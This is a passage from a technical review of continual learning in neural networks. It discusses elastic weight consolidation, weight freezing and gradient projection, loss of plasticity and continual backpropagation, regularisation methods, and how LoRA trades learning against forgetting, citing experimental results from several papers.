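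If B needs $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 1$, the setting (0.5, −0.5) satisfies both tasks. EWC with $\lambda = 2$ stops at (0.25, −0.25), leaving B half learned even though learning it fully would not have harmed A. The diagonal approximation can also protect A too little. If both weights rise by $s$, the error on A rises by $2s^2$, but the approximation predicts only $s^2$.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimate by adding random noise to the weights of networks that had each learned a single Atari game, then measuring the score. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimate is informative. They then confined the noise to weights that the estimate rated as having no effect. This noise should have been harmless, but it hurt the score as much as the noise that mostly avoided important weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident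 about which weights don't matter. One likely reason is that $F_i$ describes the network at a single setting of its weights, and a weight that has no effect there may start to matter once other weights have changed.

With more than two tasks, keeping a separate spring for each task can count earlier tasks twice. In the one-weight example with $\lambda F = 1$, the network ends at 0.5 after B, the best compromise between the two tasks. If the engineer keeps A's spring anchored at 0 and adds one for B anchored at 0.5, the two together pull the weight towards 0.25. A counts once through its own spring and again through its influence on where B's spring is anchored. A single spring at 0.5 with the combined stiffness would avoid this. Ferenc Huszár published a note on these quadratic penalties in 2018, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that the penalty is "empirically valid". *Correlation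 of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (2022) cites both.

### The original experiments on digits and Atari games

The digit experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, so the tasks were equally hard but each needed a different solution. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, with 20 passes over each. Without a penalty, the network's accuracy on task A fell as it learned task B. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of its accuracy on A, but the network couldn't learn B properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and stayed accurate on the old ones, much as in the two-weight example.

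They also compared EWC on longer sequences of tasks with a stronger baseline, ordinary training with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Baseline training stopped early whenever the average error across the tasks seen so far began to rise, and the researchers searched over 50 combinations of settings. This is close to a fair test, since early stopping is the obvious alternative to a penalty. Earlier work had achieved reasonable results on at most two shuffles, but EWC handled many more with only a modest rise in error.

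Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated EWC on shuffled and rotated digits in a paper that reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC led to much less forgetting than unrestricted training, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether the network used separate weights for different tasks. When two tasks differed only in a shuffled square of 8 by 8 pixels, they used much the same weights throughout the network. When the square grew to 26 by 26, nearly the whole image, the early layers used different weights for each task, but the layers near the output still shared theirs. Both tasks had the same ten digits as outputs, so the network didn't need separate weights there. EWC allows this sharing because it restricts how far important weights can move, not whether new tasks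 can use them.

In the harder Atari experiments, each agent played ten games, drawn from 19 that a standard agent can learn to play at human level. It switched between them in random order, returning to earlier ones. The researchers ran ten sets of games with four random seeds each. They scored every game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because learning each new game destroyed what the agent had learned about the previous ones. With EWC the agents learned to play several games, but their total was lower than that of ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

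The remaining gap reflects more than intransigence. Ten separate networks have ten times the weights and no interference, so the gap also includes the ordinary difficulty of sharing one network. The cap at 1 can shrink the gap, since it hides any loss of skill above human level. The agent also had aids besides EWC, including a separate buffer of recent experience for each game, a few game-specific weights, and a module that guessed which game it was playing. The penalty for a game began only after 20 million frames of play, which gave the agent a long initial period of unrestricted learning.

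### Freezing old weights outright

Other methods forbid changes to whatever the old tasks use. They differ mainly in what runs out.

*Progressive networks*, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, give each task a new column of weights and freeze all the earlier columns. *Brainstacks* (2026), a paper on adding skills to language models in frozen layers, describes the lateral connections through which a new column can read the old ones. Performance on old tasks can't decline, and each new task gets a full set of writable weights. But the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as Cheng (2026) notes in *Context Channel Capacity*, so the method can't be used if the network must stay the same size.

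*PackNet*, which Mallya and Lazebnik introduced in 2018, fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. After training on a task, it removes the weights that contribute least, freezes the rest, and reuses the removed weights for the next task. If it keeps half of the free weights for each task, the first task gets 50% of the network, the second 25% and the fifth about 3%. The network can still use all the weights frozen for earlier tasks when it learns the fifth, so whether 3% is enough depends on how much of what the task requires is already in those weights.

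*Gradient projection* protects directions of change instead of single weights. GPM, a 2021 method by Saha and colleagues, removes from each update any part that lies in the directions earlier tasks used. In the toy network from the first section, A's only input was (1, 0), and training on B pushes the weights along (1, 1). Removing the part along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which protects $w_1$ without anyone having to choose it. Only $w_2$ changes, and the network arrives at (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

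After B, however, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the whole plane, so no permitted direction remains. In a layer with 1,000 inputs where every task blocks 100 new directions, the eleventh task cannot change the layer. Related tasks block fewer new directions, but they may need changes along the directions that are already blocked. Projection is also stricter than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's check for harmful updates, because it blocks even changes that would have improved the old task.

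Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELLA*, argue on these grounds that strict separation collapses as tasks accumulate. Their results on T5-Large, a language model with 770 million weights, support only part of this. A method that keeps each task's added weights at right angles to earlier ones ended with an average accuracy of 71.6% on a sequence of four tasks and 65.3% on a sequence of fifteen. Their own softer penalty did better on both, at 79.9% and 73.6%, but accuracy was 6.3 points lower on the longer sequence for both methods. On the larger LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion weights, the strict method dropped slightly less than the soft one. The sequences contain different tasks, so length may not explain all of the drop, but these results don't indicate that strict separation deteriorates faster.

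*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) reports acquisition of new learning and retention separately, which makes it more useful for this question than a final average that mixes the two. Its method restricts updates according to the geometry of past inputs. Ordinary sequential training reached a final score of 35.1. A version of the method that does not use class labels reached 67.1, with 74.4 for acquisition and 80.9 for retention. The full method, which also uses class labels to keep similar classes apart, reached 71.6, with 77.9 for acquisition and 82.1 for retention. Better information about what to protect improved both acquisition and retention.

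Both versions are restricted, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much restriction reduces learning. The paper also reports that the update constraint raises the full method's retention by 22 points but its final accuracy by only 9.4 points. The smaller gain in accuracy is consistent with some loss of acquisition but doesn't prove it.

### Protecting weights in language models

EWC itself helps language models, but not enough to match better methods. In the comparison by Das Biswas and colleagues, sequential fine-tuning of T5-Large ended at 28.5% on the four tasks and 7.4% on the fifteen, and EWC raised these figures to 47.9% and 44.8%. Replay combined with LoRA reached 73.6% on the fifteen. Their own method applies the spring idea to LoRA's small added weights and multiplies each change by $1/(1 + \lambda E^2)$. This is the formula from the one-weight example, with the size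 of past changes, $E$, in place of importance.

*Sculpting Subspaces* protects directions in the full weight matrices of models such as LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral-7B. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. The method treats the strong directions as old knowledge and confines new learning to the rest. It adds no weights and doesn't require stored gradients from old tasks. The paper reports a state-of-the-art trade-off between learning and retention. But strength, like the Fisher diagonal, is only a proxy for importance, and the Atari noise test is a reason to check whether the weak directions can be changed without harming old tasks. *Brainstacks* instead uses data to choose which directions to protect. It runs validation examples from earlier domains through its frozen layers, finds the main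 directions of the resulting activity, and keeps new updates out of them.

These methods balance old knowledge against the current task. PaRSP, a 2026 method for language models, also aims to preserve the model's remaining capacity. It updates only chosen regions of the model, and only in directions that leave old behaviour unchanged (*Harmonizing the past, present, and future...*, cited in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

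A three-weight example shows why aiming only for new learning and retention may not be enough. Task A uses $\theta_1$, and task B needs $\theta_2 + \theta_3 = 1$. The settings (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) solve both tasks equally well. If the engineer then freezes every weight that B uses, the first setting leaves $\theta_3$ free for a third task, and the second leaves no weight free. The two networks score the same on the usual measures of new learning and retention until the third task arrives. An evaluator could detect the difference earlier by training a copy of each network on an extra task after every stage and comparing how well the copies learn it.

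### Does every weight-protection method have to forget?

Cheng makes a much broader claim against EWC and its relatives. The argument concerns *context*, meaning any signal that tells a network which task it is facing. Cheng defines *context channel capacity*, $C_{\text{ctx}}$, as the greatest amount of information that this signal can pass on to the weights the network uses for its predictions. For $K$ equally likely tasks, identifying the task takes $\log_2 K$ bits, and the central theorem says that

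$$\text{forgetting} \ge \left(1 - \frac{C_{\text{ctx}}}{\log_2 K}\right) \times \text{maximum forgetting}$$

whenever the bracket is positive. EWC uses the same weights for every task, so its context capacity is zero. According to the theorem it must then forget as much as possible, whatever the learning algorithm and however strong the penalty.

Cheng tested this on five tasks of two digits each, where the network must choose among all ten digits at the end. The last column below, which is not in the paper, shows the average of each task's best score during training, calculated by adding four-fifths of the forgetting to the final accuracy.

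| Method | $C_{\text{ctx}}$ estimate | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Average best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 0 | 18.7 | 97.1 | 96.4 |
| EWC | 0 | 18.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0 | 24.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| Replay | 0 | 85.9 | 12.5 | 95.9 |
| CFlow | 0 | 92.4 | 6.1 | 97.3 |
| Hypernetwork, told the task | 0.976 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 98.8 |

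The theorem predicts about 97 points of forgetting for every method with zero capacity, but three of the five such methods in the table forget far less. Part of the discrepancy comes from the last step of the proof, which drops a term of −1 and so reaches a stronger conclusion than the preceding lines justify. Restoring the term lowers the prediction for five tasks to about 64 points, but all three methods still forget less than that.

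One set of weights can serve several tasks, as (1, −1) did in the toy network, so the larger mistake is to assume that a network without context must be using the wrong weights for most tasks. An even simpler counterexample is a network frozen after the first task, which has no context signal and forgets nothing because its weights no longer change. On Cheng's benchmark it would finish with about 20% accuracy, slightly above EWC.

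The last column also helps distinguish methods that retain what they learn from methods that forget little because they learn less. Learning without Forgetting, which trains a network to keep reproducing its old outputs, forgot much less than unrestricted training, but its average best score was 28 points lower, so much of its apparent stability came from learning less. Replay forgot even less, with almost no reduction in new learning.

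EWC's row looks like training with no penalty. The network learned each pair of digits and then forgot it, as the one-weight example predicts when $\lambda F$ is close to zero. Cheng blames the diagonal approximation and, in another passage, says that the sequence of tasks had already exhausted the network's capacity. Replay reached 85.9% with the same network, which rules out the second explanation. The test is also harder for EWC than the shuffled digits were. Every shuffled-digit task included all ten answers, whereas training on only twos and threes steadily pushes the network away from answering zero or one. A sweep over $\lambda$ would show whether any setting lets EWC learn new pairs on this benchmark while retaining earlier ones.

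The hypernetwork's perfect retention doesn't settle the question either. A hypernetwork generates another network's weights from a context signal. Cheng trained it on all five tasks together for 200 rounds, while EWC and the other baselines learned the tasks one after another, so the hypernetwork had no earlier tasks to forget. The version in the table also received the task's identity, which makes the test much easier. Cheng acknowledges the joint training and says it avoids forgetting "by construction".

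When Cheng gave the hypernetwork the wrong task's context signal, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, so it was certainly using the signal. A good signal is harder to obtain on less distinctive data. On five tasks of colour photographs, a hypernetwork that knew the task scored 77.7%, and one that had to infer it from the average brightness and variation of a batch of images scored 54.4%. Using the network's gradients as the signal raised the score to 77.0%, but this requires some labelled examples of the task at test time. The original Atari agent also had a context signal, in its game-recognition module and its few game-specific weights, so even on Cheng's own terms the claim about EWC would not apply to that agent.

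## Continual backpropagation: how unrestricted training can end learning

EWC limits changes to some weights so that a network keeps what it knows. If old knowledge doesn't matter, every weight can be left free to change, but the network may still learn its thousandth task less well than its first. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks this way on long sequences of tasks and found that they often became gradually worse at learning.

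### Thousands of small tasks

The main experiment uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learns to tell apart two of 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses. It trains on 600 images from each class, going through them 250 times, and is then tested on another 100 from each before moving on to a new pair. The pairs come in random order, so the tasks don't get harder over time. The test covers only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs doesn't lower the network's score.

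On early tasks the networks reached up to 88%. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), gives 89% for an early task and 77% for the 2,000th. By then the deep network, which had five hidden layers, did about as well as a linear network, which has none and only adds up weighted pixel values. The researchers reset the output weights at the start of every task. A linear network has no other weights, so it starts afresh each time and its performance can't decline over successive tasks.

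The step size affected when accuracy began to decline. Of the three step sizes the paper shows, the largest gave the highest accuracy on the first two tasks but ended below the linear baseline. With the two smaller sizes, accuracy rose at first, then fell to just above the baseline.

These results complicate the measurement of intransigence, the gap between a restricted learner and an unrestricted one. If the unrestricted learner has lost plasticity, a restricted learner can outperform it on new tasks, which makes the restricted learner's intransigence negative. A network trained on the same task from random weights is a useful second reference.

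Dohare and colleagues made that comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An 18-layer network began with five classes and received five more at a time. It kept training on all the earlier classes (complete replay), so forgetting is unlikely to explain any decline. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. By then it had made 4,000 passes through the available data, while the fresh network had made 200.

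The decline also appeared over a sequence of 800 shuffled-digit tasks, the kind on which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had tested EWC. It was worst in small networks, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some plasticity.

In the reinforcement-learning test, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The robot learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing every episode. Researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the collapse. It involved forgetting as well as loss of plasticity, since the robot first lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

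### Why the network stops learning

The learning rule is the same on the last task as on the first. Only the weights have changed, so the initial random weights must have had useful properties that training destroyed. Dohare and colleagues measured three changes that accompany the decline.

The first is the death of units. In these networks a hidden unit computes

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b).$$

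If $w \cdot x + b$ is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so gradient descent can no longer change them, even though nobody has frozen them. On the shuffled digits, up to 25% of units were dead in this way after 800 tasks.

The weights that still change tend to grow. Large weights often make the error surface very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the flat ones. The popular optimiser Adam also makes large weights slow to correct, because it limits each change to roughly the step size. With steps of 0.001, a weight of 10 needs about 10,000 steps to reach zero, compared with about 100 for a weight of 0.1.

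The units also become more alike. *Effective rank* measures how many distinct patterns of activity a layer produces. Singular value decomposition gives the strength of each pattern. If $p_k$ is the share of the total strength in pattern $k$, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Two equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 2, but if one has 99% of the total strength, the effective rank is about 1.06. A layer can therefore have hundreds of active units and still have a low effective rank, which leaves the network very little to build on when it learns the next task.

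These measurements don't establish what causes the loss of plasticity. Dropout left all three measures about where ordinary training did but made the loss worse, so something else must also contribute.

### Replacing the least useful units

*Continual backpropagation* restores some of a network's initial randomness during training. It still computes gradients with backpropagation, the standard method. After each ordinary update, it also does the following in every hidden layer.

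1. Add one to the age of each unit.
2. Update each unit's utility, a running average of how much it contributes to the next layer:
$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$
Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights and $\eta$ is 0.99. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.1 and −0.2 currently contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.
3. Find the units whose age exceeds the *maturity threshold*, which was 100 updates on ImageNet and 1,000 on CIFAR-100.
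4. Multiply the number of mature units by the *replacement rate* and add the result to a running count.
5. When the count exceeds one, take the mature unit with the lowest utility. Draw new random incoming weights for it, set its outgoing weights to zero, reset its age and utility, and subtract one from the count.

The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from disturbing the network's answers. They also give it a utility of zero, so without the maturity threshold the algorithm would soon replace it again. The algorithm rarely replaces units, doing so about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001.

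Continual backpropagation leaves gradient descent unrestricted and adds a second kind of memory write, which erases a little of what the network has stored in order to create a unit that can learn.

On the ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation maintained plasticity over 5,000 tasks and outperformed the other methods. On CIFAR-100, it did no worse than the fresh network, finishing at 76.13%. On the constant floor, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps, although this version of continual backpropagation also included a small penalty on large weights.

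An engineer could instead restart the network for every task, like the independent learner in the theory section. On ImageNet, the restarted network would end up only slightly less accurate than one trained with continual backpropagation, but it would learn far more slowly. On the 5,000th task, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, whereas a restarted network needed about 125.

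The method does nothing to prevent forgetting. Its utility score depends only on current data, so it may replace a unit that an old task needs. Results in the robot experiments were also sensitive to the replacement rate. Dohare and colleagues expect only a small benefit when a network learns just a few tasks, because previous learning usually helps early in a sequence.

### Restrictions that preserve plasticity

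Some restrictions preserve plasticity too. *L2 regularisation* adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. On the ImageNet tasks, L2 regularisation alone let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. *Shrink and Perturb*, which combines L2 regularisation with a little random noise added to the weights, also did well. On shuffled digits, L2 stopped the weights from growing, but units kept dying and the network still lost some plasticity.

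For the robot, L2 regularization alone prevented the collapse only when the penalty was fairly strong, and then the robot got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. So the restriction that preserved its ability to learn also limited how well it could walk. With continual backpropagation, a penalty a tenth as strong was enough to prevent the collapse.

Pulling weights towards zero can itself impede learning. Suppose two weights in a chain give the output $w_2 w_1 x$. The gradient for $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$, and the gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$. If both weights are close to zero, neither changes much.

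Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, avoid this by pulling each weight towards its initial random value, $\theta_{0,i}$. Their method, *L2 Init*, minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}\right)^2.$$

Like EWC, L2 Init pulls each weight toward a fixed value, but it pulls all weights with equal strength. It pulls them toward their values from before any training, rather than values learned on old tasks. If the current task doesn't use a weight, only this pull acts on it, and the weight drifts back to a state from which it can learn.

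As in the one-weight example for EWC, the pull stops a weight short of the value that best suits the current task. The network fits that task slightly worse as a result, but it learns better later.

Kumar and colleagues compared L2 Init with six other methods on five sequences of image tasks. Measured by average accuracy during training, L2 Init was among the best three on all five and at least matched continual backpropagation on four. Pulling weights towards zero worked on shuffled digits and ImageNet pairs, but the network still lost much of its plasticity when it had to memorise random labels. Drawing new random anchors at every step, instead of keeping them fixed, worked poorly. The study used small networks to make the loss of plasticity easier to see, and it didn't measure forgetting.

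*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes two alternatives to pulling each weight back toward its own starting value. One is a penalty that keeps only the overall distribution of weights close to the initial one, so individual weights can move further. The other lets weights move freely within bounds.

### Protecting useful weights and disturbing the rest

L2 Init treats all weights alike, and continual backpropagation ignores old tasks. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, try to solve both problems with one rule. They define a weight's utility as the increase in error that would result from setting it to zero. Computing this directly would take one extra run of the network per weight, so they estimate it from the gradient and, in one version, the curvature as well. The update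 is

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(g + \xi)\,(1 - \bar U),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $g$ the gradient, $\xi$ random noise and $\bar U$ the utility on a scale from 0 to 1. At a utility of 1, the weight doesn't move. At 0, it receives the full gradient step and the full noise, which can shake it out of a state that gradients alone can't change.

In practice this gate never closes completely. The paper's sigmoid scaling of utility gives the most useful weight a $\bar U$ of about 0.73 and a weight with zero utility 0.5, so the most useful weight would move a little over half as far as a useless one for the same gradient and noise.

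Elsayed and Mahmood tested the rule on streams of a million examples. The network saw each example once, could not store it, and received no signal when the task changed. One stream shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits every 5,000 examples, which made the features already learned useless. On this stream, a streaming version of EWC kept declining, while the new rule and Shrink and Perturb held steady. Another stream shuffled the labels of photographs, so the old features remained useful. The new rule did well on this stream too. The streaming EWC was among the best methods, while Shrink and Perturb held steady at a lower accuracy.

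To check whether the gate mattered, they tried a variant that scales only the noise by utility and lets the gradient change every weight fully. This variant maintained plasticity on the shuffled digits, but it cannot stop the gradient from overwriting useful weights. Protecting useful weights therefore helps with new tasks that can reuse what the network has already learned.

Limiting how far weights can drift has different effects from preventing them from changing. L2 Init and bounds limit drift but still let every weight respond to new data. Freezing prevents change, and a gate is a milder form of freezing. Unrestricted training can accidentally have the same effect as freezing when units die and their weights stop changing.

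EWC limits where weights may go by penalizing changes to them, and a very strong penalty almost freezes them. It also adds a penalty after every task, so later tasks are more restricted than earlier ones. L2 Init keeps the same penalty throughout training, always pulling weights toward their initial values, so the thousandth task is as restricted as the first.

### Do large language models lose plasticity?

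The evidence for language models is limited and mixed. Dohare and colleagues used older, smaller networks partly because training a large language model even once can cost millions of dollars. The most direct test so far used models with up to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words and word fragments, which is far smaller than leading models.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran that test in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained eight models, the smallest with 5 million parameters, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

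Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and the 83-million model after the seventh. Larger models improved at first because experience with other languages helped. The changes were small. The largest model's score, the area under its error curve, improved by a little over 1.5% before it began to worsen. A model that has begun to decline may still learn faster than it did after the first cycle. The 27-million model took 320 billion tokens to become slower than it was at that point.

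A fitted curve relates the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline, $T$, to the number of parameters, $P$:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}.$$

Doubling a model's size therefore allows about 77% more training tokens before the decline starts. The formula predicts that the decline starts at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at roughly 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation from eight data points, not all of which lie close to the curve, to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment.

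Some of the models were also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and the three smallest of these declined too, so changing languages isn't the whole explanation. The mechanisms from image networks didn't match the timing of the decline either. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three examined most closely, had no rise in inactive units after the fifth cycle.

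*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. The paper found no such effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

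Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both results fit their formula, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the two studies measured different things. Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to growing sensitivity, meaning that after longer pretraining, a weight change of the same size destroys more of what the model knows. When they taught OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on the new task didn't decline with longer pretraining, although some older abilities did. This is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn. Limiting the size of the weight changes reduces the damage, but it can also limit what the model learns from fine-tuning.

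In the continued-pretraining experiments of *FIRE* (2026), language models that were initially trained for longer had higher error on later data. Fully resetting a model's weights gave no better results than keeping them, but partially reinitialising them did, presumably because this kept much of what the model had learned.

A restriction during the original training may also help a model learn later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks. Models with more decay than the usual setting of 0.1 generally learned the tasks better, unless the decay was extreme. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a long pretraining run, 0.1 gave the lowest error after pretraining,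 but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Each model went through only one round of fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last through many.

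## LoRA: training a small set of added weights

Engineers who fine-tune a large language model often leave its original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. The usual method is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It became popular because it needs much less computer memory than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. It also severely restricts what the model can write to memory, since it often trains less than 1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning does.

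### How the added weights work

A language model consists largely of matrices, each of which turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The engineer chooses the *rank* $r$ and the constant $\gamma$, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

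At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$. The added weights multiply $b$ by the dot product of $a$ and the input, and add the result to the output. At rank 16, there are sixteen such pairs. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the added weights.

Removing $BA$ restores the old model. While $BA$ is in use, though, the model may lose old abilities, because $BA$ can alter all 16.8 million entries of $W'$. LoRA limits how many directions a change can use, but it doesn't keep the change away from directions that old tasks need. In the toy network from the first section, learning task B moved the weights along (1, 1) and damaged task A. That change had a rank of 1, so a limit on rank would not have prevented it.

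### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, measured new learning and forgetting in Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on code and on mathematics, each in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used question-and-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, for up to 16 passes.

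They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. New learning was the share of programming problems or school mathematics problems that the model solved. Retained ability was its average score on three tests of common sense and school science. These are the highest new-learning scores at the largest rank, with Biderman and colleagues' reading of the learning-forgetting frontiers:

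| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 | Better frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.263 | 0.224 | LoRA, up to the scores it can reach |
| Code, instructions | 0.497 | 0.498 | LoRA |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.293 | 0.203 | Similar at first, then full fine-tuning |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.642 | 0.634 | Full fine-tuning |

When trained on raw text, LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning. It needed 20 billion tokens of code to roughly match what full fine-tuning had learned from 4 billion. In mathematics, its best score was below the one full fine-tuning reached at 4 billion tokens, and none of the ranks tested closed the gap.

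When trained on instructions, LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning at rank 256, but smaller ranks fell short on code. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 0.358 on code and rank 64 scored 0.417. In mathematics, rank 64 reached 0.624, close to full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to what the model had already seen. That fits the theory that a learner has to write less when the frozen weights already contain more.

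LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning, mostly when the training data was code. After 20 billion tokens of code, the retained-ability score was 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on code instructions, it was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, scoring 0.616 to full fine-tuning's 0.613 on raw text and 0.567 to its 0.559 on instructions. Raising the rank generally increased both learning and forgetting, so an engineer can use it to choose a trade-off between the two.

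The trade-off between learning and forgetting differed by domain. On code instructions, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On raw mathematical text, the two methods forgot about the same amount for a given amount of learning, until full fine-tuning learned more without forgetting more. Biderman and colleagues therefore caution that it is hard to say whether LoRA offers a fundamentally different trade-off.

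"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also found that full fine-tuning changes the weights with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual LoRA settings allow, which may explain some of the gap in learning. This doesn't prove that the task needs so high a rank, since unrestricted training doesn't penalize a high rank.

### When the rank is too small

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines studied at what point rank starts to matter. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, at ranks from 1 to 512, and tracked the prediction error. At high ranks, LoRA's error followed nearly the same curve as that of full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, the error followed that curve at first but then fell more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at smaller ranks.

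Thinking Machines interpret this as the added weights running out of capacity. The error keeps falling after that point, but more slowly. So LoRA reduces learning only a little when the training set fits within the added weights' capacity, as it did in most of their experiments. Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion tokens of raw text far exceeded that capacity.

The amount to be learned also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning on math problems, the only feedback on an attempt is whether the answer was correct, which is roughly one bit of information however long the attempt is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides about 320,000 bits. At rank 1, LoRA adds 3 million weights to Llama-3.1-8B, more than enough to store that information. In these experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

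LoRA can learn less for reasons other than a small rank. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both is unfair to one of them. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when each update averaged over many examples, and a higher rank didn't help. The likely cause is that a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix.

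How much a model learns with LoRA also depends on where the weights are added. In a language model, *attention* matrices move information between words, and *feed-forward* matrices process each word's information separately. LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone learned more than LoRA on the attention matrices alone, even though it added slightly fewer weights (240 million versus 250 million).

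### Forgetting at equal learning

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning when both had learned the same amount of new material. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. They gave it multiple-choice questions from four collections, then trained it on the ones it got wrong. They measured learning by how many of those questions it could answer after training, and forgetting by how many of the questions it had originally answered correctly it now got wrong.

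| Questions | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

When the amount learned was equal, LoRA caused slightly less forgetting on two collections and slightly more on the other two, and the totals were almost identical. On this evidence, limiting the rank to 16 did not by itself protect the old answers.

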